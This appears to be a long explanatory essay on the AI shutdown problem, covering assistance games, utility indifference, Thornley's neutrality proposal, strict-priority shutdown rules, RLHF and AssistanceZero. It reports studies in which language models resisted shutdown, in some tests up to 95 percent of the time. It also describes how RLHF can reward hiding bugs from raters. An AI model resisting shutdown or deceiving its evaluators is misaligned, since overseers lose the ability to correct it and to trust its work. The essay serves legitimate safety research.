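A more basic difficulty is that a prior over utility functions can't by itself tell the machine what to infer from behavior. The machine also needs a rule for how likely people are to act in various ways given what they want. If that rule is wrong, a broad prior only delays the error. The robot that mistook Alice's booking habit for a preference had the right answer in its prior, but each further booking made that answer look less likely. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* thinks that human irrationality does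 little harm if the machine knows exactly how people are irrational, and that the fully updated machine fails because its model of them, or its prior, is wrong.

The designer could make the machine uncertain about this rule as well, so that it considers many accounts of how people make mistakes. That would have helped with Alice. But if the machine considers too many accounts, it runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem and learns almost nothing. Designers therefore have to rule some accounts out. This lets the machine learn more, but no evidence can bring those accounts back, so it may become sure of something false.

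Even a prior over every possible utility function assumes that a person has one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values can't be weighed on a common scale. If Harriet's loyalty to her sister and her love of her work can't be weighed this way, the function the machine is looking for doesn't exist. The machine will still find the function that best fits her choices, and become more confident in it as it observes more of them.

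### Adding uncertainty on purpose

Since confidence is the problem, a designer might make Robbie assume that its readings of Harriet's tastes are much noisier than they are. Robbie would still learn, but more slowly. If it believes that the standard deviation of the noise is three times its real size, it needs nine times as many readings to reach the same confidence. A machine that reads a person's whole correspondence in an afternoon could collect the extra readings quickly.

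The extra uncertainty also burdens the person. Robbie has no need to ask if it would be justified in believing that a hotel is worth between 0 and 20, but it asks before every booking if its designer has made it act as though the range were −40 to 60. If the time and irritation of answering take away 3, Harriet gets 7 from a hotel that would have been worth 10.

Bad proposals cause a larger loss, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available. Suppose one hotel in town is worth 20 to Harriet and every other is worth 5. A robot that trusts what it knows about her proposes the best hotel. A robot that ignores all of that knowledge picks at random, which gives her 12.5 on average with two hotels and 6.5 with ten. She has no reason to refuse, since every hotel is better than nothing.

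*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes this as a balance between how well a system performs and how confident people can be that they can shut it down. The report suggests that researchers also test ways to make machines correctable without relying on uncertainty about the reward.

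## Making shutdown a separate rule

Researchers have looked for ways to make a machine accept shutdown even when it is certain that shutdown would be a mistake. Such a machine would stop whether its certainty was justified or came from a programming error. Most of these proposals change how the machine ranks being switched off against staying on, without changing its beliefs about people.

### Paying the machine for being switched off

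In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong described what they wanted from a corrigible machine. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. The machine should:

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break
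- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

Russell's Robbie meets the first condition only while it expects to gain from Harriet's decision. *Utility indifference*, a method that Armstrong proposed and the four researchers examined, removes that dependence by giving the machine a bonus for being switched off. Let N be the value the machine expects from its plan if nobody presses the button, and S the value if somebody does. The bonus is N − S. If p is the probability of a press, the plan is worth

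(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N

Since p drops out, the machine gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. If Robbie expects its errands to be worth 12 and shutdown to be worth 0, the bonus is 12, and Robbie won't give up anything to keep Harriet away from the button, even if it is sure that she is wrong.

The same calculation shows where the method fails. If the button breaks, p falls to zero and the plan is still worth 12. If a repair would reduce that value by 0.1, to 11.9, Robbie leaves the button broken. Robbie also has no reason to put a button on any second robot it builds to help with the errands.

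Robbie also plans as though nobody will press the button, because only N counts. Suppose Harriet is 90 percent likely to switch Robbie off before dinner is ready. A fried dinner is worth 12 if Robbie finishes it and −50 if Robbie shuts down with hot oil on the stove. A cold dinner is worth 10 if finished and 0 otherwise. The true averages are −43.8 for frying and 1 for the cold dinner. With the bonus, Robbie values them at 12 and 10, so it starts frying.

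The machine also does not treat a press of the off switch as information. It lets Harriet switch it off but gains nothing from her decision, so unlike Russell's Robbie, it has no reason to offer her that choice.

### Why a useful machine cares about its off switch

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the problem to three conditions. A machine should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. His theorems suggest that competent machines will often try to influence the button.

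Suppose a robot can leave the button alone, in which case there is a 50 percent chance that somebody presses it. It can also interfere, either lowering the chance to 10 percent or raising it to 90. If staying on is worth 12 to the robot and shutdown is worth 5, its options are worth:

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5
- make a press less likely: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 5 = 11.3
- make a press more likely: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.7

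The machine interferes to stay on because staying on is worth more to it than shutdown. If shutdown were worth more, it would interfere to get itself switched off. Any difference in value is enough, however small, as long as interfering carries no penalty.

Thornley's proof makes six assumptions. Five are fairly ordinary consistency requirements, for example that the robot's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the robot doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

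A robot with no preference between staying on and shutting down could avoid interfering with its shutdown button. But according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, Thornley proved that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. They add his observation that a robot which looks ahead may accept a loss now to be able to manipulate the button later.

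### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes giving the machine incomplete preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the machine either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. If it regards them as exactly equal, any improvement to one makes the machine prefer that one. For example, if a robot regards running for an hour and collecting 3 coins as exactly equal to running for a day and collecting 5, offering it a sixth coin for the day makes it prefer the day. With incomplete preferences, it can lack a preference between the hour and the day whether it would collect 5, 6 or 500 coins for the day.

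A *trajectory* is a machine's whole run until it shuts down. Thornley wants machines to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A coin-collecting robot would prefer 6 coins to 5 in a day-long run, but have no preference between any day-long run and any hour-long one. It would choose the length at random and then do as well as it could within that length.

A robot that merely chose at random could still interfere with its button half the time. Thornley therefore has to extend the argument from choices between certain outcomes to choices between gambles. He proved that such preferences, together with some other conditions, make a machine *neutral*. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neutral machine, roughly, maximizes expected utility while treating the probabilities of different lengths of time before shutdown as fixed.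 It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

In the kitchen example, this works better than utility indifference. A neutral Robbie takes the 90 percent chance of interruption as given, compares −43.8 with 1, and makes the cold dinner. But it still wouldn't give up anything to repair a broken button, because the repair would only change how long Robbie is likely to run.

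Russell's machine accepts shutdown because it believes this serves people. Thornley intends his proposal as a backstop for a machine that has learned the wrong goal, so the proposal can't rely on that belief. If Carey's machine with the wrong formula were neutral, it would still choose the wrong action, but it wouldn't resist shutdown. Both the case for Russell's deference and many arguments that machines will resist shutdown represent a machine's preferences with a single utility function. *The Veto Variable*, which argues that a confident machine has an incentive to weaken people's power to override it, therefore makes an exception for machines with preferences like those Thornley proposes.

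### Training a machine to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to choose at random how long to run, while pursuing their goals effectively within each length. Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and a language model.

Their robots collect coins on a grid. Each grid has a time limit and a button that delays shutdown by some number of steps. A robot plays the same grid many times in a row, and the reward for a coin depends on what it did in earlier runs:

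reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most that the robot could collect in a run of the length it chose. The other factor discourages the robot from choosing the same length repeatedly. In it, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, n is how many times the robot has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

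Suppose λ = 0.8, there are two lengths, and the robot has chosen the long run three times in a row. In the fourth run, the factor is about 0.72 (0.8^1.5) if it chooses the long run again and about 1.40 (0.8^−1.5) if it chooses the short one. The runs look identical to the robot, so it can't keep count of its choices and does best by choosing at random.

The researchers trained grid robots with two standard learning algorithms, called PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins collected, given the length of the run. "Neutrality" is 0 if the robot always picks the same length and 1 if it picks both equally often:

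| Robot and training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model, ordinary reward | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model, new reward | 1.00 | 0.97 |

After ordinary training, the language model chose the long run in all 1,000 test questions. After the new training, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, and always took the better coin. The researchers were surprised that the grid robots were more useful than the ordinary ones. They suspect that choosing at random kept the robots from memorizing the training grids, where the ordinary robots did better.

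These results show that the training teaches random choice of length, which is only the first part of Thornley's argument. A more direct test gave the language model the option of influencing a human overseer to delay its shutdown. The ordinary model did so in 91 percent of 100 cases and the retrained one in 47 percent. Each question had two options, so a model that had only learned to pick at random would interfere about half the time, while a truly neutral one would almost never interfere.

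The same team later ran a test that separates these explanations. They asked two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whether to delay shutdown at some cost to their score within each length. The average probability of delaying fell from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. Llama started below 50 percent and moved further from it, so randomness can't explain the change. However, Llama overgeneralized and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score within each length.

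The drop from 62 to 30 percent is real progress, but a machine that gives something up to delay its shutdown three times in ten is a poor backstop. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and environments are simple, and that teaching a machine robust neutrality could be as hard as teaching it human preferences. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier, because a trainer can observe how long a machine ran and reward it accurately, whereas nobody can observe whether a machine has understood what Harriet wants.

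### Preferences that a person can't rank

Benavoli and colleagues keep Russell's three principles and also use incomplete preferences, but they attribute them to the person. Suppose Harriet must choose between a hotel near her sister and one near her office, and she can't say which matters more. If Robbie insists on an answer, she might pick the first this week and the second next week. Her answers would look careless even though she made no mistake.

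Robbie may then stop deferring to her, as it might with anyone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if Harriet can instead say that she can't compare the hotels, and is otherwise rational, deferring to her is never worse for Robbie than its other options. They criticize the usual way of training language models on human feedback because it makes people choose between two answers even when they can't compare them.

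Letting people decline to choose should help with this source of error. It doesn't solve the problem when the robot is confident and Harriet simply makes mistakes, so Benavoli and colleagues add a rule about shutdown.

### Giving shutdown strict priority

They start from three requirements. The robot should never block a shutdown when Harriet has told it to shut down. It should never cause a shutdown when she hasn't told it to. And its ranking of tasks should not depend on its ranking of shutdown instructions, or vice versa. The robot's score must then be a sum of two parts, one for following her instruction and one for its tasks.

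Suppose following the instruction earns 10 points and each errand earns 4. With two errands left, Robbie gets 8 for ignoring "shut down" and 10 for complying, so it complies. With three errands left, ignoring the instruction earns 12, so it carries on. A bigger bonus only postpones the problem, because a long enough list of errands outweighs any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would make Robbie useless, because infinity plus 4 equals infinity plus 1 and Robbie couldn't tell a good errand from a bad one.

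Strict priority avoids this by keeping the two parts separate. Robbie first compares its options on whether they follow the instruction, and looks at the errands only to break a tie:

| Option after "shut down" | Follows the instruction | Value of errands |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 |
| Finish three errands first | 0 | 12 |
| Finish a million errands first | 0 | 4,000,000 |

Robbie shuts down because shutting down scores 1 rather than 0 in the middle column, which decides the choice however large the numbers on the right are. "Non-Archimedean" in the paper's title refers to this priority, under which no number of small gains adds up to the large one.

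The designer has to set the priority. If Robbie learned everything from Harriet's choices and the records left out whether she wanted a shutdown each time, it would learn whichever preference was more common and always favor either staying on or switching off.

Giving a rule strict priority can block useful actions when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot for which "do not kill" comes before every task. Any car journey carries some small risk of killing somebody, so the robot may refuse to drive to a shop for coffee. They think a shutdown instruction causes less trouble because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, switching off an airplane's autopilot is safe if a pilot is ready to take over.

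This answer works once Harriet has given the instruction, but it is less convincing if Robbie also aims to follow her future instructions. Suppose one plan gives Robbie a 99.9999 percent chance of hearing her next "stop" but no time for errands, while another gives it a 99.9998 percent chance and time for all of them. Under strict priority, Robbie would choose the first plan and spend the day making sure it could hear her.

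There is a loophole if Robbie doesn't maintain the channel for shutdown orders. The model begins after Harriet has decided whether to order a shutdown, but suppose Robbie can influence that decision. If she gives the order and Robbie complies, it scores 1 for obedience and 0 for errands. If it keeps her from giving the order, it hasn't disobeyed, so it scores 1 and 12. Because the obedience scores are tied, the higher errands score gives Robbie a reason to stay out of earshot. Thornley's neutral machine has no such reason unless staying out of earshot also improves its work within a run of a given length.

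Strict priority also makes Robbie obey mistaken orders, whatever is at stake. In the model, Harriet can misjudge tasks, but she always means what she says about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the instruction is simple. But the toddler in the self-driving car could press a button labeled "off". Under Russell's third principle, the car could treat the press as evidence and weigh it against what it knows about toddlers, whereas under strict priority it needs a separate rule about who may give the order. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build their two-part ranking into a real system.

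### Thorstad's case that the problem is overstated

Thorstad questions whether these remedies are worth their drawbacks. He examines the claim that it is hard to build a competent machine that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks the claim's defenders have left out several assumptions they need, though he doesn't claim to refute it.

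Thorstad points out that Thornley's theorem concerns a machine that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting on the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to shut down. It can infer from the request that people see a danger, which may make shutdown look better. Contrary to Thornley's sixth assumption, a machine that cares about respecting people's wishes would also distinguish between tampering with a shutdown button before a request and tampering with it afterwards.

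The first of these replies is Russell's, as Thorstad notes, and works only as long as people's requests can still change the machine's mind. The second assumes that designers have made the machine care about people's wishes. Thorstad answers that a machine that cares imperfectly is very different from one so indifferent that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him.

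He also criticizes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about machines in situations that their training didn't cover. The theorem assumes that a machine is equally likely to have learned any reward that fits its training. If shutdown is best in a new situation under one of these rewards, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state, one the machine can keep returning to, gives a second reward that fits the training just as well. Shutdown is no longer best under the second reward if the machine gives enough weight to the future. With nine such states, shutdown is best under at most one in ten of the rewards that fit the training.

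Thorstad replies that machines generalize from experience. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. This is a good objection to treating every reward as equally likely, but it is less reassuring about shutdown, since Thorstad agrees that a machine may have had little practice with shutdown requests and that more practice would be useful.

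His complaint about lost value concerns Thornley's neutral machines. Suppose a robot can collect 1 coin in two steps, or delay shutdown by three steps and collect 2. An ordinary robot always delays and gets 2 coins, while a neutral one delays half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral robot would still choose the short run half the time and average about 500. Both robots get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length.

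Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss arises only where a machine could extend its own run and people would benefit if it did. Robbie loses nothing if Harriet decides when it works. But she would sometimes want it to keep itself running, for instance by recharging before a long errand, and a neutral Robbie won't go out of its way to recharge if a flat battery counts as a shutdown.

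Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem alone doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, but even a small chance that a machine has the wrong goal can justify installing a safeguard. How much performance a designer should give up for it depends on how often real machines resist shutdown, which has to be measured in experiments.

### A narrower Second Law

Benavoli and colleagues cite Asimov's laws as an example of strict priority. In Asimov's story "Runaround", though, the laws have finite strength, so a lower law can offset a higher one. Under strict priority, the robot Speedy would have obeyed even a casual order despite any danger to itself, and would have walked into the gas.

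A strict shutdown rule restores part of the Second Law. It covers a single order, so it avoids most of the trouble with interpreting requests such as fetching coffee. It may also be stronger than Asimov's version, which lets a robot disobey to prevent harm, as Powell's old robot did on Mercury. Benavoli and colleagues would put "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" together at the top, but they don't explain which takes priority if the two conflict. A robot that puts shutdown first can stand still while the person who stopped it dies, while one that puts saving lives first can refuse to stop because it is confidently wrong about a danger.

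Thornley's proposal is less like a law, since a neutral machine need not value obedience. It just has no reason to give anything up to run longer, and people still have to supply a shutdown button that works. Utility indifference is similar in this respect.

Obeying a mistaken order to stop usually does less harm than ignoring a correct one. Suppose Harriet would lose 12 in errands if Robbie obeyed a mistaken order and 3,000 if it ignored a correct one. Robbie should shut down if the order has more than a 0.4 percent chance of being correct. Russell's robot would reach the same decision if its estimates were accurate. A robot with a strict shutdown rule would stop even if it had wrongly put the chance at zero.

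## How far existing AI systems follow the principles

Robbie, the robot in Russell's assistance games, exists only in theorems and small simulations. Today's AI assistants are mostly language models, which developers usually train first to imitate human text and then adjust using people's judgments of their answers. In both stages the model learns from human behavior, as Russell's third principle requires, but neither stage makes it explicitly uncertain about what people want.

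### Imitating human text

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Russell suggested a related idea in his interview with 80,000 Hours, that a machine could build a general prior about human preferences from books, since novels show people making choices and sometimes reveal why. It could then refine that prior for each person it dealt with, for example if it learned that someone was a vegan.

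Pretrained language models have learned from much of the evidence about human preferences. In Russell's example, a household robot cooks the cat because it doesn't know that owners love their pets. A current language model is very unlikely to make that mistake, which weakens the argument that machines will misread ordinary requests because they lack common sense.

Predicting what people write is different from serving them. If half of the replies to a certain kind of message are cruel, a model that predicts well will give cruel replies half the time, whatever the reader would prefer. Pretraining can also lead a model to imitate goals it has no use for. Text includes many people who want coffee and characters who plead for their lives, and a model that imitates them well will express the same wishes.

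*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes how researchers once considered applying inverse reinforcement learning to a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet. This would yield a reward function representing human values, which a second machine would then maximize. The post calls the plan very naive and says that people recognized many problems with it at the time. One problem is that the second machine would have a fixed objective.

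### Learning a reward from human judgments

The second stage is often reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form it works like this:

1. The language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each answer a score.
3. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

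DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah explained the appeal of human feedback in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. A handwritten reward function specifies the best behavior in every situation that could arise, including ones nobody has checked. With feedback, people only have to judge particular cases.

Step 2 usually assumes that people are noisily rational, with β = 1 and an answer's score in place of its utility. Suppose people pick a short answer over a long one 75 percent of the time. The reward model then scores the short answer about 1.1 higher, because people pick it three times as often and e^1.1 is about 3. The difference in scores is the same whether everyone mildly prefers short answers or three-quarters of people strongly prefer them and the rest strongly dislike them.

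In the second case, a machine built on Russell's principles would initially assign a 75 percent probability to a new user wanting a short answer, then look for signs of which group she belonged to. The reward model has instead averaged the two groups into one typical person. It can still use clues in the request, so a user who asks for detail may get it. But if the request contains no clues, a language model that maximizes the reward model's score gives everyone the short answer.

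The reward model usually stays fixed during step 3, while the language model is being adjusted, so a high score counts as success even if the score is wrong. Developers may later collect new judgments and train another reward model, but RLHF still largely follows what Russell calls the standard model. The difference is that people supply examples of what they like instead of writing down the objective.

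RLHF also differs from Russell's third principle, which treats a person's approval as evidence of what they prefer, and evidence that may be misleading. RLHF trains a reward model to predict approval and a language model to obtain it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people giving feedback can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behavior, which gives a model an incentive to deceive or manipulate them. For example, if a person is unlikely to notice a bug in a program, the model can score as well by hiding the bug as by fixing it.

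*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for explicit uncertainty, and its argument also counts against standard neural networks, which learn a single best estimate of what people want. This is a fair criticism of the usual reward model, but it doesn't show how a trained language model will behave. A model trained to maximize a fixed score can still learn to infer a user's wishes during a conversation, and may ask about them if asking tends to earn a high score.

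### Why a chatbot might guess instead of asking

Russell co-wrote *AssistanceZero* with seven other researchers, so its criticism of RLHF is a fairly recent indication of his view. *AssistanceZero* says that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that training for highly rated single responses discourages it from asking clarifying questions or hedging. It similarly criticizes programming autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot for predicting what the user will type next instead of doing something that complements it.

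Some invented numbers show how judging one response at a time can have this effect. A user asks a chatbot to shorten a report, and the chatbot is 70 percent sure that she wants it cut by half rather than down to a page. The person judging its response gives a correct guess 10 points, a wrong guess 2, and a question 5, because a question leaves the report as long as it was. Guessing then averages

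0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

so the chatbot learns to guess.

Now suppose the whole conversation counts. The right version is still worth 10 to the user, minus 1 if she has to answer a question first, or minus 5 if she has to read the wrong version and explain the mistake. Asking is worth 9 and guessing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, so the chatbot should ask. If it were more than 80 percent sure, it should guess.

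The incentive to guess comes from scoring single responses, and developers could weaken it by scoring whole conversations or by rewarding useful questions more. Laidlaw and colleagues infer the problem from the training method and don't measure how often language models ask questions. Even a model that asks often may have learned only to do so for certain kinds of request. Russell's machine asks because it calculates that the answer could change what it should do, so it should also be able to detect when an unfamiliar kind of request calls for a question.

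### Keeping learning and acting together

RLHF learns a reward first and acts on it afterwards. Shah, Freire and colleagues, including Russell, argued against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). On TalkRL, Shah described the separated design as two modules, one to figure out what people want and another to do it. He favoured the assistance game, which he credited to earlier work. In it, a single strategy covers both learning and acting, so the machine can plan around what it expects to learn later.

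In the paper's example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere. It hasn't been told whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but every pie needs dough. It should make the dough now and ask about the filling when she is free.

Say that the right pie is worth 12 to her, a wrong one is worth 3, and each hour of delay costs 2. The dough takes an hour, and she will be free in an hour. The robot has three plans:

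- guess the filling and bake at once: (12 + 3 + 3)/3 = 6
- find out what she wants before starting: 12 − 2 = 10
- make the dough while waiting, then ask: 12

To choose the third plan, a robot must be able to do something useful while it is still uncertain and then use her answer to decide the rest. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't do this, and neither can one that acts on its best estimate and never returns to the question.

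Combining learning and acting also helps the robot choose its questions. If the kitchen has only apples and cherries, it doesn't matter how much she likes blueberries. A separate learning module trying to model her tastes as accurately as possible might still ask about them. A robot choosing questions to help it make a better pie would ask only about apples and cherries. If she took the apples out of the fridge, it could treat that as an answer and not ask at all.

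These advantages are greatest when people are present while the machine works. During much of a language model's training, no user is present, and developers rely on recorded judgments or automatic scores. The argument therefore applies more to how an assistant should behave in use than to how developers should train one. To train an assistant this way, developers would also need a stand-in for the person and a way to solve a much harder game than those in the small examples.

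### An assistant that can't see the blueprint

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to apply Russell's principles in a version of the video game Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint with help from an assistant. The assistant can see the person's actions but not the blueprint. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either does so incorrectly. The shared score and hidden blueprint make this an assistance game, with the blueprint standing in for the person's preferences.

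The building site measures 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Over 10^400 goals are possible, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. An assistant can't consider that many blueprints one at a time, but houses have a lot of structure, so the assistant can infer much of a wall from a few of its blocks.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated person who imitated human players. The resulting assistant contributed nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the person's actions and even a sensible guess about the blueprint is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the easiest thing for the assistant to learn was that placing blocks usually loses points, so it learned to do almost nothing.

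The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a term that encouraged correct placement. The share of the house it built rose to 7 percent. They warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may have an incentive to stop the person from working so that it can place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, it gains nothing from taking over work that the person would have done equally well.

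AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating possible moves, which it can do because the rules and scoring of each game are built in. In the Minecraft game, the assistant is not told what the person will do next or which blocks will score. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both, along with which actions look promising and how well the game is likely to go. For each position on the site, the network estimates the probability of every type of block that the blueprint might contain, and it revises these estimates as the person builds.

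If a block is 60 percent likely to belong in an empty position, placing it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the assistant has a reason to place it despite the uncertainty. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation once the person has marked its outline, need very little information, while others, such as adding the final decorations, depend on what this particular person wants.

With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house. The simulated person placed or removed 158 blocks, down from 200 when working alone, and the pair finished 80 percent of the house, up from 71 percent. The trained assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off its lookahead and let the network choose its actions directly.

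### Why the simulated person matters

To predict what a person will do, the assistant needs a model of how people act on their goals. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. One was approximately noisily rational, as in much of the earlier work by Russell and his colleagues. It predicted people's actions very poorly and built far too fast, finishing 99 percent of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80 percent. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and even the better ones finished only about 40 percent in that time.

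The most useful model combined imitation with planning. It built at about the same rate as real people and predicted their actions almost as well as pure imitation did. The assistants trained with the two models that only maximized reward, one of which was the noisily rational model, did worst. This is a practical reason to doubt that noisily rational choice describes human behavior well enough for the third principle, even in a game where everyone knows exactly what they want.

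The researchers recorded only 18 sessions with five people to train the models that imitate human players. That was enough data for building houses from a visible blueprint, but it may not be enough for goals that people can't describe or for mistakes that differ from one person to the next.

### Comparison with other ways of training

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint and acted only when it was confident, much like an autocomplete tool. The other then learned from recordings of an expert human assistant. This resembles *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a language model on examples of good answers before RLHF. All of them worked with the simulated person that combined imitation and planning:

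| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that predicted the builder's actions held back when it was unsure, which prevented mistakes but made it nearly useless, so caution alone isn't enough. AssistanceZero also had incomplete information, but it could weigh the value of acting against the risk of being wrong.

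The researchers didn't test full RLHF, so the table doesn't show that assistance games work better than it. They explain that RLHF usually compares single actions, and that it's hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. This is a reasonable concern in Minecraft, but a chatbot's answers are much easier to compare, so RLHF might do better there.

The researchers also tested the assistants with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a real expert. The order varied because people get faster as they learn a house, and the researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. Participants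 also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

Participants were impressed by how the AI assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. It treated the broken block as evidence about the blueprint, consistent with Russell's third principle, and had no separate rule for obeying corrections.

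The averages are rough because the study had only 16 participants, and an expert was still clearly more helpful than the assistant. Even so, the study is good evidence that assistance games are not too hard to solve outside toy problems, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The assistant had no off switch to protect, it couldn't ask questions in words, and either player could easily remove a misplaced block. The researchers drew the training and test houses from the same collection, so the assistant's expectations suited the test houses. The assistant also had no fault like those in Carey's machines, which went wrong because their designers had left out or mistyped something important.

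### Applying the method to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could replace RLHF with a similar game. A language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see. The two would exchange messages until the simulated user ended the conversation, and another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the whole conversation counts towards the result, the assistant would benefit from asking questions when a task is too complicated to describe in a message or two.

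The design also makes deception less rewarding. An assistant that convinced the simulated user that an unfinished task was done would get a low score, because the judge would compare the result with the original description. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that a program has to pass. If some were hidden from the user, the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs she hadn't noticed.

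The proposal moves part of the problem to the simulated user and the judge. If the judge misses a kind of fault, the assistant can learn to commit it, just as it can learn to exploit the mistakes of people giving feedback. If the simulated user answers every question clearly, the assistant may rely too much on what real users tell it. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. So the game could teach an assistant to handle its uncertainty about each user well, while the rules for judging success stayed as fixed as a reward model.

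Russell has continued to work on assistance games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 paper he wrote with Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and others, studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. The person knows something about the situation that the assistant can learn only from the person's actions. The paper measures how far the pair fall short of the best joint strategy they could have followed, and gives the first efficient learning methods for this setting with a proven guarantee. The guarantee concerns how well the two cooperate and does not establish whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

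### What shutdown tests measure

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), as Thorstad reports, also tested directly whether language models let people switch them off. They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

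All three models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the request. Thorstad cites a test by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of DeepMind's interpretability team, in which three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the researchers explained how to comply. The models also stopped when the researchers told them they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions rather than from a firm aim to stay on.

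Clearer instructions didn't always help, however. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports another finding by Schlatter and colleagues, that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the *system prompt*, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. System prompts are supposed to take precedence, but developers can't assume that a model will obey a shutdown instruction just because they put it there.

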